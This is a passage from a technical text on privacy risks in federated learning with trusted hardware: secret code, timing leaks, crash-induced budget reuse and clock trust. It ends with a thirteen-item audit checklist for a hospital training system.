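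A company may want to keep part of its program secret, such as the way it processes each person's text. Eichner and colleagues explain that this is safe for differential privacy only if the secret part processes one person's data at a time and stores nothing afterwards. Otherwise, the secret part could replace the results for 1,000 people with 1,000 copies of Alice's. The program would clip each copy correctly, but Alice would count 1,000 times, making her rho a million times larger.

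If some noise values take longer to generate than others, an operator who times the program may be able to estimate the noise and subtract part of it. The operator of Google's system can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. Choosing uploads at random provides extra privacy only if the choice stays secret, so Daly and colleagues don't claim that benefit. Using the standard formula for random batches here would give too small an epsilon. *Federated Learning in Practice* recommends building such requirements into the access policy or the open-source program so that outsiders can check them.

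A crash can make a system use its privacy budget twice. If the hospitals' training failed in the last round and they started again with fresh noise, anyone who saw both runs would have two noisy versions of each result, and rho would be about 1 instead of 0.5. An operator who could force ten complete runs would raise rho to 5 and epsilon from about 6 to 23. Reusing the same noise wouldn't help if the operator controlled the inputs, because the operator could run the program with and without Alice's record and subtract the first results to get her exact contribution.

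Google's key service therefore records the program's progress each time the program releases a result. Suppose the program saves its state after every round, releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may continue from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205. Restarting from an earlier state would release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

If a hospital repeats a round and hides a new update with the old mask, the server can subtract the two messages and learn how the updates differ. To prevent this, the hospital should either resend exactly the same message or agree on new masks and count the round twice in the privacy budget.

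Promises to delete data depend on a clock, and a TEE has no reliable clock of its own. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, phones don't upload data if the key service's time is clearly wrong. But an operator could supply old times after the upload and keep the data readable for longer than promised. A limit on how many times a program may use the data is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a clock.

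### An auditor's checklist

The following checks are for the hospitals' system, but most of them also apply to a commercial service.

1. Name each possible adversary and state whether it follows the protocol. Confirm that the design still protects patients if six hospitals conspire with the server.
2. Follow one patient's record from the hospital's database to the finished model. Note every place where someone could read the record or the update computed from it.
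3. List every decryption and signing key, who can use it without anyone else's approval, and who would notice if they misused it.
4. Build the program from its source code and compare the hash with the attestation and the public log.
5. List everything the program reads after it starts. The measurement should cover each item, or the measured program should limit its effect.
6. Present an old attestation, one with debugging switched on and one from a processor generation with known flaws. The system should reject all three.
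7. Check the signed records to confirm that at least 14 verified hospitals took part in every round and that all participants received the same model.
8. Recalculate the privacy budget. Include repeated rounds, discarded versions of the model and patients with records at more than one hospital.
9. Stop a machine in the middle of a round and restore an old backup. The system should refuse to release a result again with fresh noise.
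10. Have a test hospital skip the clipping, then change its records after committing to them. The other participants should refuse to continue with it in both cases.
11. Run membership attacks on the finished model and compare the results with the stated privacy limit. Measure accuracy separately for children and for patients with rare diseases.
12. Send very different queries from an outside clinic and check whether the length or timing of the encrypted messages reveals which is which.
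13. Find out who can change the programs, the policies or the list of hospitals, and whether the hospitals can object before a change takes effect.
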